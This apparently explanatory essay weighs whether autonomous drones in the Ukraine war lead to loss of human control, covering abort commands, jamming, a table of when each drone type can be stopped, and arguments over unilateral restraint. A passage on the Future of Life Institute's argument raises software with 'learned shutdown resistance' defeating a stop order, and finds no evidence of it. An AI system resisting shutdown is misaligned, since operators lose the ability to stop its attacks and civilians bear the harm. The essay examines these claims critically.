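The 2015 open letter predicted that if any major power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, an arms race would be "virtually inevitable" and the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". It argued that because they need no rare materials, they would reach the black market, terrorists and warlords planning ethnic cleansing.

The letter was right about the price and the materials. The drones in Zaporizhzhia carried a computer that anyone can buy for a few hundred dollars, and Azhnyuk's module is cheaper. Banning military development may not keep the weapons from such groups, because the parts are ordinary commercial products. A ban would help more if the difficult part is the software, which armies can train on thousands of hours of combat footage and test at the front.

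That software is hard to keep secret on a battlefield. Ukrainian specialists read the memory of a captured Russian computer, and an armed group with a good engineer might do the same with a similar wreck. A group that copies the design has no reason to include an abort command, since a drone without a receiver is simpler to build and harder to trace. Rules about recall will therefore restrain governments much more than terrorists.

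### The Future of Life Institute's argument

The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* contains an early version of the worry that military pressure would produce unstoppable weapons. It argued that these weapons "would be designed to be extremely difficult to simply 'turn off'" so that the enemy could not thwart them, and concluded that "humans could plausibly lose control of such a situation". The institute's page is undated, but a copy on the blog Aerial Navigation is from February 2018.

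The argument is that military pressure leads designers to make weapons hard to turn off, and that such weapons lead to a loss of control. The evidence for these two steps is very different.

Jamming in Ukraine has largely confirmed the first step, at least where the enemy is trying to turn weapons off. Military pressure reliably makes weapons harder for the enemy to stop, but one of the resulting designs, the fibre-optic drone, leaves the pilot in control until impact. Whether a weapon's own side can still stop it depends on cost, distance and whether anyone asked for an abort command to be built in.

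The second step is partly true by definition. Operators lose control of a drone with no receiver once it launches, even if it has no advanced AI. The institute was therefore right that the risk exists "even with narrow AI", meaning software built for one task. However, it made this argument straight after a warning about an arms race leading to an AI war with mass casualties, so it seems to have meant losing control of a whole conflict. There is little evidence for that. An army whose drones ignore all messages can still stop launching them, and a small drone's battery runs out in well under an hour.

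Governments would be more likely to lose control of a conflict if software also decided when to launch drones that cannot be recalled. Suppose two countries each had a system that answered incoming drones by sending its own. Neither government could end the exchange by recalling its drones, and each would be afraid to switch off its launchers first. No public evidence shows that such a system exists. Stopping the exchange would also depend more on shutting down the launchers than on giving the drones receivers for recall signals.

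The institute has added that weapons will be unpredictable by design, because they must overcome enemy countermeasures. Jones made the same point in 2020. But a weapon can be unpredictable to the enemy and still predictable to its owner. A drone that weaves at random inside a fixed area is hard to shoot down, but its crew still knows where it can go. The claim is more worrying if the software also varies which targets it attacks.

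A later institute page on the risks of advanced AI says that militaries "could lose control of a high-performing system designed to do harm". This argument no longer relies on the enemy trying to switch the weapon off. Software would need something like learned shutdown resistance to defeat a stop order it had received, and no public evidence shows this in a weapon. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, also said that "humanity is losing control" of AI in war, in an interview reported in TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty*, though he called this a subjective opinion. His view is notable because he commands so many drones, but he did not report a weapon that had disobeyed.

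### Weapons that resist the enemy and obey their operator

Most people in this debate could accept a weapon that withstands enemy interference and still responds to its own side's commands. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) discusses combining human control, design limits and oversight throughout a weapon's life. The Future of Life Institute would ban weapons that target people, are highly unpredictable or escape meaningful human control, and it treats controllable weapons separately.

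How far engineers can achieve this depends on the weapon and where an army uses it.

| Weapon | When its own side can stop it | What limits the harm otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic drone | Until impact, unless the cable breaks | Without the cable, it usually crashes |
| Radio drone with terminal guidance and a receiver | Until jamming cuts the link, often in the last few hundred metres | The pilot has chosen the target, and little flight time remains |
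| Long-range drone that navigates by camera | Wherever a satellite or relay signal gets through | The planner's choice of place |
| Drone that searches a heavily jammed area | Rarely, once it is inside | A timer, a small area and a narrow type of target |
| Interceptor that hunts other drones | During the approach, but hardly in the last seconds | Nobody is aboard the target, though debris can hit people below |

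The difficult case is a drone that searches a jammed area for a long time, because it has the most time to encounter a civilian or a surrendering soldier and the least chance of receiving an order. A receiver is still worth having, since the jamming may have gaps, but an army cannot rely on it for safety. In such an area, the army has to limit the weapon before launch, or use another weapon if people might be nearby.

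Al Carns, a former British defence minister, wants these weapons to have an option to "take the human out of the loop", according to Antena 3. An option is easier to reconcile with human control than a permanent setting, since a commander could turn it on against warships at sea and leave it off near a town. The commander would still have to use it sparingly, even when jamming was heavy and the pressure to win was great.

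Any abort channel also gives the enemy something to attack. A reader commenting on Bruce Schneier's *Kill Switches for Weapons* (2014) objected that an enemy who found "one tiny error" could make a weapon useless. Separate codes for each drone protect against a stolen code, but not against a mistake in software that every drone shares. The danger is greatest for expensive weapons that an army cannot quickly replace. An abort channel adds little risk to small radio drones, because the enemy can already attack their command channel.

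### Can one side hold back alone?

In an October 2026 interview with the Washington Post, which appears in Spanish in Prensa Libre's *Exministro de Defensa de Ucrania afirma que los robots con IA son*, Fedorov said that Ukraine's main task was to survive. He expected Russia to build fully autonomous drones without communication links, and argued that Ukraine should build them first, gain the advantage and set the rules. He said regulation could come later. Hoskins expects any country to reason this way: "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible."

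Fedorov has a financial interest in the answer. He is setting up a defence technology company whose first investors include Alex Karp, the head of the American software company Palantir, according to The Indian Express' *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches ‘Army of Robots’ initiative*. His argument about survival doesn't depend on that interest, and he was making similar arguments before he left office. Even then, some Ukrainian commanders thought a rapid move to robotic warfare was out of touch with the reality of the trenches, according to Dnes.bg.

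Being first may also be worth less than Fedorov suggests. Azhnyuk estimated in July 2025 that Russia was about a year behind Ukraine in drone autonomy, and a year later Russian drones were flying into Zaporizhzhia without antennas. Fedorov himself warns that Russia quickly copies new technology and mass-produces it, according to Censor.NET's *Former Defence Minister Fedorov announced launch of "Army of Robots"*. A one-year lead can save many lives, but it is too short for Ukraine to dictate rules that Russia would follow.

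An interviewee in LB.ua compared restraint with the United States giving up nuclear weapons while the Soviet Union carried on, but agreed that a human should make the final decision to attack. These views are compatible, because an army can develop a weapon and learn how to defend against it while limiting how its own soldiers use it. Ukraine already does roughly this. According to UNITED24 Media, its defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets, although the country has no official policy framework for these weapons. iDNES.cz's *AI drony samy určí, kdo zemře* notes that Russia appears to have no such limit.

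Ukraine could put abort commands on its drones whether or not Russia did the same. The military disadvantage of doing so depends on Russian jamming and hacking, and a drone that obeys genuine orders but continues its attack without a link loses very few attacks. Periodic authorisation would be harder to adopt, because Russia could defeat every drone that used it by jamming, and an army with too few soldiers would struggle to accept that.

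A ban on letting software choose human targets falls somewhere between the two. If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, his drones achieved little, so Ukraine has probably not given up much so far, though it will give up more if the software improves. Ukraine also benefits from the ban, because Russian soldiers who know they can surrender to a drone have a reason to do so.

Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, which kept making them in secret even after both countries signed a treaty banning them. The United States could take this risk because it had nuclear weapons, and because biological weapons were of doubtful use in battle. Ukraine has no comparable protection. It can probably keep its ban for as long as drones that hunt by themselves remain no better than piloted ones, but if Russia's self-hunting drones become much better, Ukrainian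 commanders will be under great pressure to drop it.
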